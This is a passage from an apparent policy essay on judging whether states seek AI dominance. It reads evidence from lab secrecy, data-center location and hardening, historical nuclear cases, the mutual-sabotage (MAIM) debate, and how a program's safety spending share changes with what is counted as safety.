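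The travel limits may be only weak evidence of Beijing's aims. As Nusca points out, China has held the passports of academics, public employees and state company executives for years. The focus on AI and the reach into private firms are new, but a government with this habit might restrict AI researchers whatever it wanted from AI. If 80% of dominance-seekers and 60% of security-seekers with such a habit would do so (these numbers, like the others in this section, are invented), the likelihood ratio is 1.3, and a 20% estimate of dominance-seeking rises to 25%. The same policy would be much more surprising in the United States. If 30% of dominance-seekers and 5% of security-seekers with American laws and customs would adopt it, the ratio is 6, and a 20% estimate rises to 60%.

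### Ordinary reasons for secrecy

Frontier labs have many reasons for secrecy that are unrelated to a bid for dominance. The most obvious is commercial, since a lab that publishes a better training method gives its competitors research it paid for. Scientists kept work from their rivals long before there was an AI industry. In January 1939 Szilard heard of a telegram from Paris calling Joliot's experiments secret. He attributed the secrecy to a scientist's usual fear of being beaten to the next result, but he had little doubt that the experiments concerned fission. Joliot did begin fission experiments late that month, although Weart finds it unclear what the telegram was about.

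Labs also fear theft, because a rival with a stolen copy of the weights can run a model without paying to train it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect their weights from well-resourced states without government help. So even a government with purely defensive aims could have good reason to bring in security clearances, guards and counterintelligence officers.

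Some models could help criminals break into computers or make weapons, which is the reason Anthropic gives for restricting its Mythos models to vetted users. A government may also simply want to keep its best engineers at home. The table shows which parts of secrecy an observer would expect to see under each motive.

| Part of secrecy | Commercial advantage | Protection against theft | Keeping dangerous abilities from criminals | Retaining talent |
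|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished methods | Yes | Yes | Only on dangerous subjects | No, since researchers like to publish |
| Withheld weights | Yes, if the lab sells access | Yes | Yes, for the most capable models | No |
| Classification | No | Yes | For some test results | No |
| Clearances | No | Yes | For a few staff | No |
| Travel limits | Rarely, since contracts are cheaper | Yes | No | Yes |
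| Bans on foreign staff | No, since they shrink the hiring pool | Yes | No | No |
| Bans on foreign investors | No, since they make capital scarcer | Yes | No | Yes, if a buyer would move the team abroad |

Little can be inferred about an American lab from withheld weights alone, because it could withhold them for commercial reasons or to prevent misuse. China's limits on travel and foreign capital, combined with open weights, best fit an effort to retain talent. However, ambitious researchers may avoid a field that takes away their passports, and Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told a Chinese-language newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for retaining talent. The Next Web also relays reports of other Chinese fears, including that a foreign government might detain executives as leverage. Beijing has reason to take that seriously, because Canada arrested Huawei's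 chief financial officer at Washington's request in 2018.

A desire to prevent theft would explain every row of the table, so it is the hardest explanation to rule out. States seeking security and states seeking dominance share this motive, because both lose if a rival steals their work. Heavy security at a lab therefore shows that someone considers its contents valuable, but does not by itself show which aim the state has.

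Secrecy would reveal more about a state's aims if it covered what its AI could do as well as how it worked. A state that wants to deter attack or sell its models has reasons to show its abilities while guarding its methods, whereas a state planning a surprise has reasons to hide both. But states seeking security sometimes hide their abilities too. The Soviet Union did not announce its first atomic bomb test in August 1949. *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (Holloway, 1996) recounts that the world learned of it three weeks later from President Truman, after American instruments had detected the explosion. A weaker state may prefer to hide its first weapons until it has enough to deter an attack on them.

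### How alarm spreads from one state to another

Governments tend to adopt the stricter forms of secrecy after they come to see AI as a matter of survival. Scholars call this change *securitization*, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. The idea comes from a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) stresses that, on their account, security depends partly on people constructing and perceiving an issue as one of life and death. One minister may describe a data center as an industrial investment while another describes it as a threat to the nation. If the public and the legislature accept the second description, the government can take measures it could not otherwise justify, such as confiscating an engineer's passport.

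*The dual-use security dilemma and the social construction of insecurity* (Lupovici, 2021) combines securitization with the security dilemma. Officials describe a rival's dual-use technology as dangerous to win support for measures against the rival. The rival's response to those measures makes the first state feel less secure, and the cycle continues.

The American chip controls of October 2022 show how such a cycle could begin. Washington justified them by pointing to Chinese supercomputers that helped design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the United States was "not seeking a decoupling from China". But Kot cites Western observers who interpreted the controls much more harshly. One analyst thought they would openly block China from becoming an advanced economic peer, and a chip industry expert said that five years earlier he would have called such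 rules an act of war. If Western observers could see the controls that way, Chinese officials who wanted to treat AI as a matter of national survival could easily make their case.

Some later Chinese measures closely resemble earlier American ones. The 2022 American controls barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and Beijing's 2026 rules restrict Chinese technicians from giving certain help abroad. The United States has restricted American investment in Chinese AI since January 2025, and in April 2026 China told its labs to refuse American money. Both governments now block some of the same investments, and each cites its own security as the reason.

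This pattern fits Lupovici's account but doesn't prove it. Lupovici was writing with cyber technologies in mind. In 2017, before the chip controls, Beijing published a plan that set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Even if it had never felt threatened, the Chinese government might have wanted to keep its engineers.

The timing and scale of a new secrecy measure are worth checking against the rival's own measures. Fear or retaliation is a plausible explanation when a state restricts something soon after its rival restricted the same thing, but a weaker one when the state moves first or goes much further than the rival did. A state seeking dominance can use its rival's last move as a pretext, so a close match doesn't rule out hostile aims. It mostly makes the new secrecy weaker evidence of them.

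Public opposition to securitization can also be informative. *Security-defence nexus in flux* (2023), a study of the Netherlands, treats dual-use labels and export controls as forms of securitization and examines which actors want more of it and which want less. When companies and universities openly oppose new controls, an outsider can see that the country has not settled on treating the technology as a security matter. In countries where such opposition is dangerous, its absence is much weaker evidence that the matter is settled.

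### Overestimating Germany

When a state keeps its work secret, frightened observers tend to assume the worst. In April 1940 the American government's uranium committee heard, essentially correctly, that Germany had set aside a large section of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin for uranium research. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, and fission had been discovered there. Many Allied scientists assumed that the Germans had a head start and were using it.

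Germany decided not to build a bomb. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg in 1942 what he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum, and Speer concluded that the physicists were not serious. Holloway has seen an estimate that the whole German project had about 1,000 people, while the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 at its peak. Because the German work was secret, the decision to keep it small was secret too, and an outsider couldn't easily tell whether the program had stalled or was growing.

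The Allies did have some evidence against the existence of a large German program. Early in the war Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Birmingham, read published lists of lectures at German universities. Most of the physicists were teaching their usual subjects in their usual places, which suggested that no huge project had taken them away. Flyorov used similar reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion, inferring a secret program from the absence of published work on fission. By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that no large German program existed, but the American commander, General Leslie Groves, wanted stronger proof. His investigators found it in November 1944, in the papers of German physicists at Strasbourg.

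Fear of a German bomb had helped persuade the United States to build its own, and the project continued after that fear had gone. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because Germany no longer posed the danger that had led him to join.

Secrecy can lead outsiders to underestimate a rival's progress as well as overestimate it. In 1945 many Western officers and politicians thought the Soviet Union was too backward to build an atomic bomb for many years, and the program's secrecy allowed that belief to last until the test of 1949. The error then shifted toward overestimation, with advocates of the hydrogen bomb arguing that the Soviets might already be ahead in developing one. Holloway writes that the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb program before the test of August 1953 and assumed that Moscow was working as hard as it could. Moscow was working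 on a hydrogen bomb, but some of its physicists spent the years until early 1954 on a design that never worked.

### Misreading Iraq

The mistake about Iraq was worse because analysts treated concealment as proof. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after the Gulf War of 1991 his government lied to United Nations inspectors, hid documents and, until 1995, denied having had a biological weapons program. When Iraq obstructed inspections again in later years, American and British analysts concluded that it still had something to hide. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed most of its weapons in 1991, but it did so secretly and without adequate records, so it could not prove they were gone.

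Saddam had other reasons to be secretive. He told his American interrogators that he feared looking weak to Iran, and letting inspectors enter any palace might also have helped his enemies find him. Analysts gave such motives too little weight. They also misread some attempts to comply. In 2002 American intelligence intercepted an order to remove the words "nerve agents" from Iraqi wireless instructions. It sounded like a cover-up, but captured records later suggested that the officers were trying to make sure inspectors would find no leftovers from the old program.

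Suppose an analyst in 2002 thought it 60% likely that Iraq had banned weapons, or odds of 3 to 2. If 90% of armed governments and 60% of unarmed ones in Saddam's position would obstruct inspectors, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and Iraq's obstruction should have raised the estimate to 69%. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out some 700 inspections without finding stockpiles. They would always find none if Iraq was unarmed. If they would also miss a well-hidden arsenal half the time, the estimate should then have fallen to 53%, below the original 60%.

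A presidential commission found in 2005 that many analysts had not lowered their estimates because they took the lack of evidence as a sign of how good Iraq was at deception. An analyst who would treat both finding weapons and finding none as signs of guilt learns nothing from the inspections. Anyone who treats a Chinese lab's silence as a sign of a military project and its publications as a cover for one makes the same mistake.

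### What openness is worth as evidence

Security-seekers and dominance-seekers both have many reasons for secrecy, so finding it seldom changes an estimate of a state's aims much. Openness can change the estimate more if the state gives up something it would need for dominance. Suppose a country's leading lab has the best model in the world and publishes the weights immediately. Every rival now has the same model, and the lab can't take it back. If 30% of security-seekers would allow this but only 5% of dominance-seekers would, publication is six times as likely under a security-seeker, and a 20% estimate of dominance-seeking drops to 4%. If the lab keeps the weights private, as 70% of security-seekers and 95% of dominance-seekers would require, the estimate rises only to about 25%.

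Most cases are less clear. A lab that is behind gives up much less by publishing, because the leader already has something better. It may even benefit, since free models attract users and take revenue from the leader. If 60% of security-seeking states and 50% of dominance-seeking ones would let a trailing lab publish, then seeing one publish lowers the estimated probability that its state seeks dominance from 20% to 17%. Chinese labs have mostly been behind, so their openness so far is only mildly reassuring about Beijing's aims. It would be much stronger evidence if they took a clear lead and kept publishing.

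A lab can also publish its second-best model and keep the best one secret. Until the hidden model appears, outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company has released everything or is a year ahead of its own releases.

Open publication can also coexist with a hidden program. American physicists continued to publish on many subjects while some of their colleagues built the bomb, and in March 1946 the editor of *The Physical Review* sent papers that had been withheld to be printed, as APS News (2024) reports. A hidden AI program would benefit from an open field because it could use everything others published without sharing its own work.

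Research on algorithms is particularly easy to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers came up with about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end Nvidia chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a hidden program would eventually need far more chips, and probably a concealed data center, to match the frontier.

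It would also need people. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter at the frontier, and many of them publish, speak at conferences and change jobs in public. If two hundred of them stopped doing so within a year, someone with Flyorov's knowledge of the field would probably notice. The International Atomic Energy Agency already analyzes scientific literature systematically for its nuclear safeguards, and Scher suggests doing the same for AI. This method will become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, because copies of a model can work in secret without any researcher ceasing to publish.

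An analyst who treats secrecy as an indicator also needs a normal level of openness to compare it against. The leading American labs stopped describing their best models in detail years ago for commercial reasons, so a further reduction in what they disclose would be hard to notice and harder to interpret. Chinese labs still publish enough for a change to stand out. If several of them stopped releasing model weights in the same month, with no new law or business model to explain it, a foreign analyst would have good reason to ask whether the government had ordered it.

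## Where data centers are built and how they are protected

A state that keeps its AI research secret still has to house its chips in data centers, which are large, hot and expensive. A government planning a bid for dominance has good reason to think that rivals will want to destroy them. An outsider might therefore learn something about a state's aims from where it builds its data centers and how heavily it protects them. Since March 2026, though, governments with modest aims have also had reason to fear attacks.

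### What an observer can see

In *Methodology*, its explanation of how it tracks AI data centers, the research group Epoch AI describes three features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories. Cooling units with fans on top cover the roof or surround the building, backup generators stand in rows beside it, and a substation connects it to the grid. An analyst can count the fans on a satellite image and estimate how much heat they remove, and from that roughly how much power the chips use.

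A data center with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which analysts use as a unit of AI computing power, would need 175 to 200 megawatts and cost about $5.5 billion to build. Nvidia's standard server holds eight of these chips and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 12,500 servers would draw about 130 megawatts. That is enough for about 120,000 American homes, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) equates 6 megawatts with about 5,500 homes. Epoch AI estimates that other computing equipment adds 14% to the servers' power use, and that cooling and similar overheads add a further 20% to 40%.

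Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimated in September 2026 that Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, held the equivalent of 199,000 H100s and had 237 megawatts of power for its computers. Epoch AI expects the equivalent of 904,000 H100s on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. Computing power would then be about four and a half times as high, but electrical power only two-thirds higher, because newer chips do more work per watt. An analyst who can measure a site's electrical power but doesn't know which chips it uses could therefore badly misjudge its computing power.

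| Feature | What an observer can see | What it might suggest | A common innocent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Size, construction dates, cleared land | How much a state or company is investing | Commercial demand |
| Cooling | Type of unit, number of fans | The approximate amount of computing | Commercial demand |
| Power supply | Substations, gas turbines, generators | Preparation to run without the grid in wartime | A long wait for a grid connection |
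| Guards | Fences, gates, checkpoints | The owner values what is inside | Thieves and protesters |
| Burial | Tunnel entrances, excavated rock, air shafts | The owner expects bombs | Cheap space in an old mine |
| Air defense | Radars, missile launchers | The state expects an attack | An enemy within drone range |

Outsiders can also use images to check what owners claim. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives the example of Khazna, an Emirati company. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures of its new data center in Ajman were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that the foundations were unfinished. In Memphis, Tennessee, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a site where xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had been offered permits for 15. A government would also find it hard to lie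 about the size of a site that foreigners are already watching.

### What imagery cannot show

Overhead images cannot show what a data center's chips are being used for. The Federation of American Scientists notes that once a site is built, the visible signs of activity may amount to some parked cars. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can detect heat sources about 3.5 meters across, which could help show whether a data center is running. But chips give off the same kind of heat whether they are answering students' questions or simulating a missile.

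*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that to learn what a data center is running, states would need security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, or people willing to talk. It treats satellite images as a supplement to these methods. Outsiders often don't even know who is using a data center. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative, and it says that arrangements between AI companies and data center owners are often secret. If analysts can't tell which company uses an American site, they will struggle to tell whether a foreign site does work for an army.

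Their coverage is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that its database held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States, where companies must file public permits for generators and buildings. Foreign analysts can study American data centers much more easily than American analysts can study Chinese ones, although Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on a Huawei site at Horinger in China.

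### What made Fordow suspicious

Analysts of nuclear programs have long faced a similar problem, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about the plant only four days earlier, probably because it had learned that Western governments knew.

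Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Each of Iran's centrifuges could do about one separative work unit (the standard measure of enrichment) a year, so the whole plant could do about 3,000. A large power reactor needs roughly 100,000 units a year, so Fordow would have taken more than thirty years to make one year's fuel. The material for a bomb takes about 5,000 units starting from natural uranium, and far fewer starting from the low-enriched uranium that Iran was already making at its main plant in Natanz. Fordow was much too small to fuel a reactor, but it could have produced enough material for about one bomb a year. President Obama said that its size and configuration did not fit a peaceful program.

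Iran replied that it wanted a backup in case someone attacked Natanz, and that it had chosen a mountain for the same reason. That fear was reasonable, since Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States later bombed Fordow in June 2025. The burial was therefore fairly weak evidence of a weapons program. The plant's size was much stronger evidence, because fear of bombing does not explain why Iran would build a plant too small to fuel a reactor. The secrecy added to the suspicion, since the IAEA held that Iran was required to report the plant as soon as it decided to build it.

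Even so, Fordow was better evidence that Iran wanted the option of building a bomb than that it had decided to build one. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped working on weapon design in 2003, and no public evidence shows that Iran ever made a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium at Fordow.

### A similar mismatch in AI

The equivalent in AI would be a data center whose size and location do not fit its stated purpose. Suppose a government says that a guarded site in the mountains runs software for its tax office, but the cooling equipment suggests that it holds 100,000 H100s. An AI data center of that size would cost $5.5 billion, and no tax office needs one. Fordow was too small for its stated purpose, but a suspicious AI site would more often be too large, because training a frontier model takes far more computing than most ministries could use.

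A lack of customers would be another clue. A company that spends billions of dollars on a data center normally has lenders to satisfy and wants to sell computing time, so a commercial explanation would be hard to believe if no company claimed the site, no cloud provider listed it, and it had its own power plant. A poorly connected data center could still have an ordinary business, though, because text takes up very little capacity. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting some chips' outside connections to a level that would still let them serve text to users but not efficiently join a training run spread over several sites.

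A small site could be suspicious too. Two thousand chips under a mountain would be too few for a large cloud business but enough to adapt and run a model that someone else had trained. But governments also keep their classified networks in small, protected data centers, and ordinary operators in the United States, China and Europe have put data centers in old mines and Cold War bunkers. An analyst would need to know much more before concluding that such a site was for weapons work.

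The mismatch test is weaker for AI than it was for uranium. Physics determines how much enrichment a reactor or a bomb requires, but nobody knows how much computing a militarily decisive AI model requires, and the amount keeps falling. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year, so a model that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have required only about 1,000 in 2024. A government can also describe its site as a national center for AI research and industry, which could plausibly be almost any size. And no treaty obliges states to declare their data centers, so a state that keeps one secret breaks no rule, whereas the IAEA considered Iran to have broken one.

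### The attacks of 2026

In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, reports that another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai a month later and that Iran declared eighteen large technology companies legitimate targets.

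According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, the strikes on Amazon's buildings also cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. In September Amazon concluded that it could not restore access to data stored only at two of the sites. Most customers had recovered from backups or by copying data they could still reach.

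Then, in October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. The attack disrupted email, payments and navigation across Russia. Days later, Ukraine hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the Yandex strikes will hardly affect the global AI race, since Russia is years behind, but they may set back Russia's efforts. The sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which use American chips that Russia can't easily replace.

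The UAE has responded with plans for almost every kind of *hardening* (protecting a site against attack by burial, reinforcement, dispersal or air defense). Reuters described the plans on September 11, 2026, in a report The Straits Times carried as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The country had intended to build a five-gigawatt AI campus on ten square miles of Abu Dhabi. Four of Reuters' six anonymous sources said it would now probably spread the project across a network of sites. Officials were considering putting some buildings underground and the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and builders will probably use blast-resistant concrete.

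These plans are not final. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, told Reuters that work was progressing as planned. The first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, will stay where it is with some added protection. The review is fairly clearly a response to the threat from Iran. Officials began it soon after Iran started firing on the Gulf states, and in a video released in April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map.

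The UAE is in no position to dominate the United States or China through AI, because it depends on American chips and partners and agreed to cut its AI ties with China to get them. But an analyst who knew only the new design might suspect a bid for dominance, since it includes buried halls, air defenses and military data stored inside mountains.

### Hardening before and after a threat

Hardening data centers is better evidence of a state's aims when it comes before any threat. A state that plans to seek dominance has a reason to prepare early, because its own program may provoke an attack. A state that would accept parity has less reason to expect an attack and would rather spend the money on chips.

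Suppose that before anyone had attacked a data center, 20% of dominance-seekers and 4% of security-seekers would have buried a large one. (These numbers are invented, as are the others in this section that describe imaginary states.) The likelihood ratio is 5, so an analyst who had put the probability of dominance-seeking at 20% would raise it to 56% after seeing the excavation. Now suppose that after an attack on a neighbor, 90% of dominance-seekers and 70% of security-seekers would harden their sites. The ratio is only 1.3, so seeing a state harden its sites would raise the same 20% estimate to 24%.

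Outsiders can often work out the order of events. Epoch AI uses free, frequent satellite images to see when builders first clear land, and the same archive could show when they began to dig. If the UAE's tunnels had dated from 2024, the March attacks would not explain them. But planners may have chosen an underground design a year or two before digging began, in response to a threat that was recent then.

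The first threat can also be hard to date. Prominent Americans openly discussed attacks on rivals' data centers in 2025, and a cautious Chinese planner could have taken those discussions as a warning. The strikes on Amazon and Yandex have since given planners everywhere a precedent to cite, so a government that starts burying its data centers in 2027 can plausibly say it is acting defensively even if nobody has threatened it directly.

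The type of protection may then be more informative than the date. Interceptors and thick concrete are sensible precautions against drones, but they would not protect a data center from a great power's most advanced missiles. A state that puts its largest training site under a hundred meters of rock is preparing for an enemy with very heavy bombs. If its only known enemies have drones, an analyst should ask whom else it expects to fight. What the state protects also matters. After the attacks on the Gulf, almost any government would want to shield the computers that run its banks and hospitals. If a state left those exposed and buried only a site for training frontier models, it would be harder to argue that the state was simply protecting essential services.

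A partly protected site can also be misleading. The Modern War Institute points out that data centers depend on local power and water supplies and on data cables, all of which an enemy can attack. An owner that seriously expected a long war would protect the power and cooling as well as the building. If the data hall is buried but its power line is exposed, the site may be a publicity project, or its owner may only be worried about thieves.

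### Private data centers on army bases

In late November 2026 the US Army invited developers to lease land at nine of its bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, for commercial data centers. Wilkins (2026), in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*, reports that the army prefers projects that combine a data center with a power plant and will not consider a data center alone. Interest seems strong, as Myers (2026), in *The Army wants to build a better data center*, reported in June that an earlier call for ideas from industry had drawn 200 proposals.

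If companies accept the offer, a foreign analyst will see AI data centers inside military fences, with armed guards and their own electricity. These sites would look much like a secret weapons program, even though the Army has announced the offer publicly, the developers can be private companies or nonprofits, and the tenants may be ordinary businesses. Developers have a commercial reason to build on bases, which have plenty of land, because data centers are unpopular with many American voters. The Army created the wider program to bring private investment into defense infrastructure.

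An ordinary location does not rule out military use either. The U.S. military already uses commercial models, and its work could run in an unremarkable building next to a shopping center. A remote location is not a reliable sign of military use, since the Modern War Institute reports that 67% of planned American data centers are in rural areas, where energy is cheaper. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, but that alone does not show that the site has a military purpose.

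The army's offer could still make American aims harder to judge later. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities because inspectors would have more trouble getting in. A military cluster for training AI would also stand out less on a base that already had several commercial ones. A hedging state would value that concealment, although there is no sign that the army intended it.

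### The argument that rivals will sabotage a bid for dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) has strongly influenced the American discussion of attacks on data centers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that great powers will try to stop a rival from building AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival that controlled such a system could dominate every other state, and one that lost control of it would endanger everyone, so other states would rather disable the project than wait.

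Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to deter bids for dominance, much as the prospect of retaliation deters a nuclear attack. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A rival state could begin with espionage and then secretly corrupt a training run, perhaps through a bribed employee. If that failed, it could openly hack the cooling system or a nearby power plant. Missile strikes would come later, though they think these would probably be unnecessary.

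The arrangement depends on data centers remaining vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attempts to bury them would mostly fail. An underground site could take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and push a project's total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Cooling it would be difficult, and adding ten times as many chips later would be prohibitively hard. Hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise it, and rivals could sabotage it during the long construction.

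If the argument is right, a rival has less reason to start a war early when data centers are exposed, because it can watch a program grow and stop it later if it becomes threatening. Protecting the sites has the opposite effect, because a rival that expects to lose its chance once the tunnels are finished has a reason to strike during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend formal understandings not to fortify data centers, since even rumors of fortification could cause alarm. They cite as a precedent the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against each other's missiles. They also want large data centers built far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people, and on their view a remote site could be a sign of restraint.

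### Objections to the argument

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that AI has the features that made nuclear deterrence effective. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and it's unclear which step should trigger an attack. Rivals may be unable to find a data center or see what is happening inside it. An attack might also provoke a war. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a Chinese leader might decide that sabotage was riskier than American dominance.

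They also point out that the owner can rebuild. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, so it will install as many chips over the next year as it has now. If an enemy destroyed 90% of the current stock, the country would still have 110% of today's level a year later, assuming it could get the chips and had somewhere to put them. That would leave it a little under a year behind. The delay could matter in a close race, but it would not permanently stop a determined state.

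A reply posted below their article defends the paper. It suggests that a fairly clear trigger would be a project that uses thousands of AI systems to do AI research without human help. The reply argues that such a project would probably take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. It adds that a state could threaten to attack any project that tried to build a large underground data center.

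That last suggestion would be dangerous for states like the UAE. If great powers treat burial as proof of a bid for dominance, a country that buries its data centers to protect them from Iranian drones may attract a much stronger enemy. A workable understanding would have to permit some defenses, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did by allowing each side a small number of interceptors at specified places. An AI version could permit drone defenses and blast walls while forbidding deep tunnels for training sites. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a data center above ground would remain vulnerable to hypersonic missiles, so a great power could still destroy it.

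The events of 2026 support part of the sabotage argument. They showed that relatively cheap drones can put data centers out of service, and Ukraine hit several in a nuclear-armed country without provoking a nuclear response. They also weakened Wildeford and Delaney's point that governments consider missile strikes on data centers unacceptable. But Iran and Ukraine were already at war, and they attacked mainly to retaliate and harm their enemies, not to stop a rival from building superintelligence. The strikes are therefore weak evidence of what China or the United States would do in peacetime.

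### Whether exposed sites can reassure a rival

A state could try to prove its restraint by deliberately leaving its data centers open to attack. In principle this is a better signal than spending money, because the risk depends on the state's aims. Its main rival has little reason to strike unless the state tries to gain dominance, in which case the state may lose its chips when it most needs them.

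Most data centers today, however, are exposed because that is the cheapest way to build them. Under the numbers used earlier, 80% of dominance-seekers and 96% of security-seekers would have left a large site unburied before anyone had attacked a data center, so seeing one above ground would have lowered a 20% estimate of dominance-seeking only to 17%. After an attack on a neighbor, 10% of dominance-seekers and 30% of security-seekers would still leave their sites unprotected, so seeing an unprotected site would lower the estimate to 8%. Continued exposure therefore becomes more informative after such attacks, even though hardening becomes less so, at least when the state could afford protection but chose not to build it. A poor or slow-moving government might leave its sites exposed whatever its aims.

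Exposure is also slow to reverse. A normal AI data center can go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI, and an underground one would take several years longer. If a state later decided to build underground, its rivals would have time to respond.

This reasoning fails if the state has a second site that nobody knows about. Suppose that dominance is worth 30 to a state, and that its rival would notice a bid from an exposed site and destroy the site in time in 80% of cases. The expected gain from trying is 6. If the state can do the decisive work at a hidden site, which the rival would find and destroy in time in only 20% of cases, the expected gain is 24. The hidden site is therefore worth up to 18 to the state. The state could then leave its known data centers exposed at little risk to its plans, and its rival could infer almost nothing from the exposure.

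In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) find that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to conceal them. Below that size, the cooling equipment starts to look like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a site with 100 chips fits in a 12-meter shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult. A state might also be able to hide the electricity supply. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, which produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts each and don't need the public grid.

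A state could also divide training among smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, which together would match a single cluster of 100,000. Each site would draw only about 6 megawatts. If dividing the training made it cost 30% more, a government could easily afford it. When they wrote, it was uncertain whether this would work well at the largest scale, but they expected it to become practical.

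Even 100,000 hidden H100s would be only about a ninth of what Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to have in 2028. A state might struggle to overtake its rivals with so few chips. But it could train a model openly at the exposed site, copy it to the hidden one, and run it there. A rival that bombed the exposed site after training was complete would destroy the chips but not the copy.

Exposed sites can therefore reassure a rival only if it has a fairly complete account of the state's chips. Compiling one may be more feasible than searching every mountain, because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips and the machines that produce them. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track new chips from the factory onward, but would find it harder to track chips already in circulation. According to Epoch AI figures they cite, researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million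 AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect many of the rest to be traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000.

A small error in estimating how many chips a state's known data centers hold could hide a large number of chips elsewhere. Suppose a state has bought a million chips and its known data centers appear to hold 900,000. The missing 100,000 might be in storage or spread among universities. But if the analyst's estimate for the known sites is a ninth too high, those sites hold only 810,000 chips, and 190,000 are missing. Epoch AI expects its power estimate for a single site to be off by a factor of more than 1.4 about one time in five. Errors at different sites partly cancel out, but a wrong assumption about which chips a country uses would affect the estimates for every site. Without inspectors to count the chips,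 a rival could not tell whether the exposed sites were the whole program.

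## The share of effort given to safety

A rival that could count every chip a state owned would still want to know what the state was using them for. It might ask how much of the work goes to safety, meaning the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm. A government determined to win a race has more reason to cut that work than one that would accept parity and can take longer, because a researcher who spends the year testing models isn't building the next one.

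The share of effort given to safety is a ratio:

safety share = effort on safety ÷ total effort

To calculate the share of effort given to safety, an analyst has to define both the safety effort and the total. Effort could mean money, staff, computing power or published papers, and the total could be a lab's research or everything the lab does. "Safety" covers at least four kinds of work: preventing loss of control over a model, preventing misuse by criminals, making answers reliable, and enforcing rules about content.

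### How one program can score 2% or 20%

Suppose a program spends $10 billion a year, of which $6 billion goes to running models for customers and $4 billion to research and development. The research budget includes $200 million for preventing loss of control, $200 million for preventing misuse, $300 million for reliability and $100 million for content rules.

| What counts as safety | Share of all spending | Share of research and development |
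|---|---|---|
| Loss of control only ($200 million) | 2% | 5% |
| Loss of control and misuse ($400 million) | 4% | 10% |
| The above and reliability ($700 million) | 7% | 17.5% |
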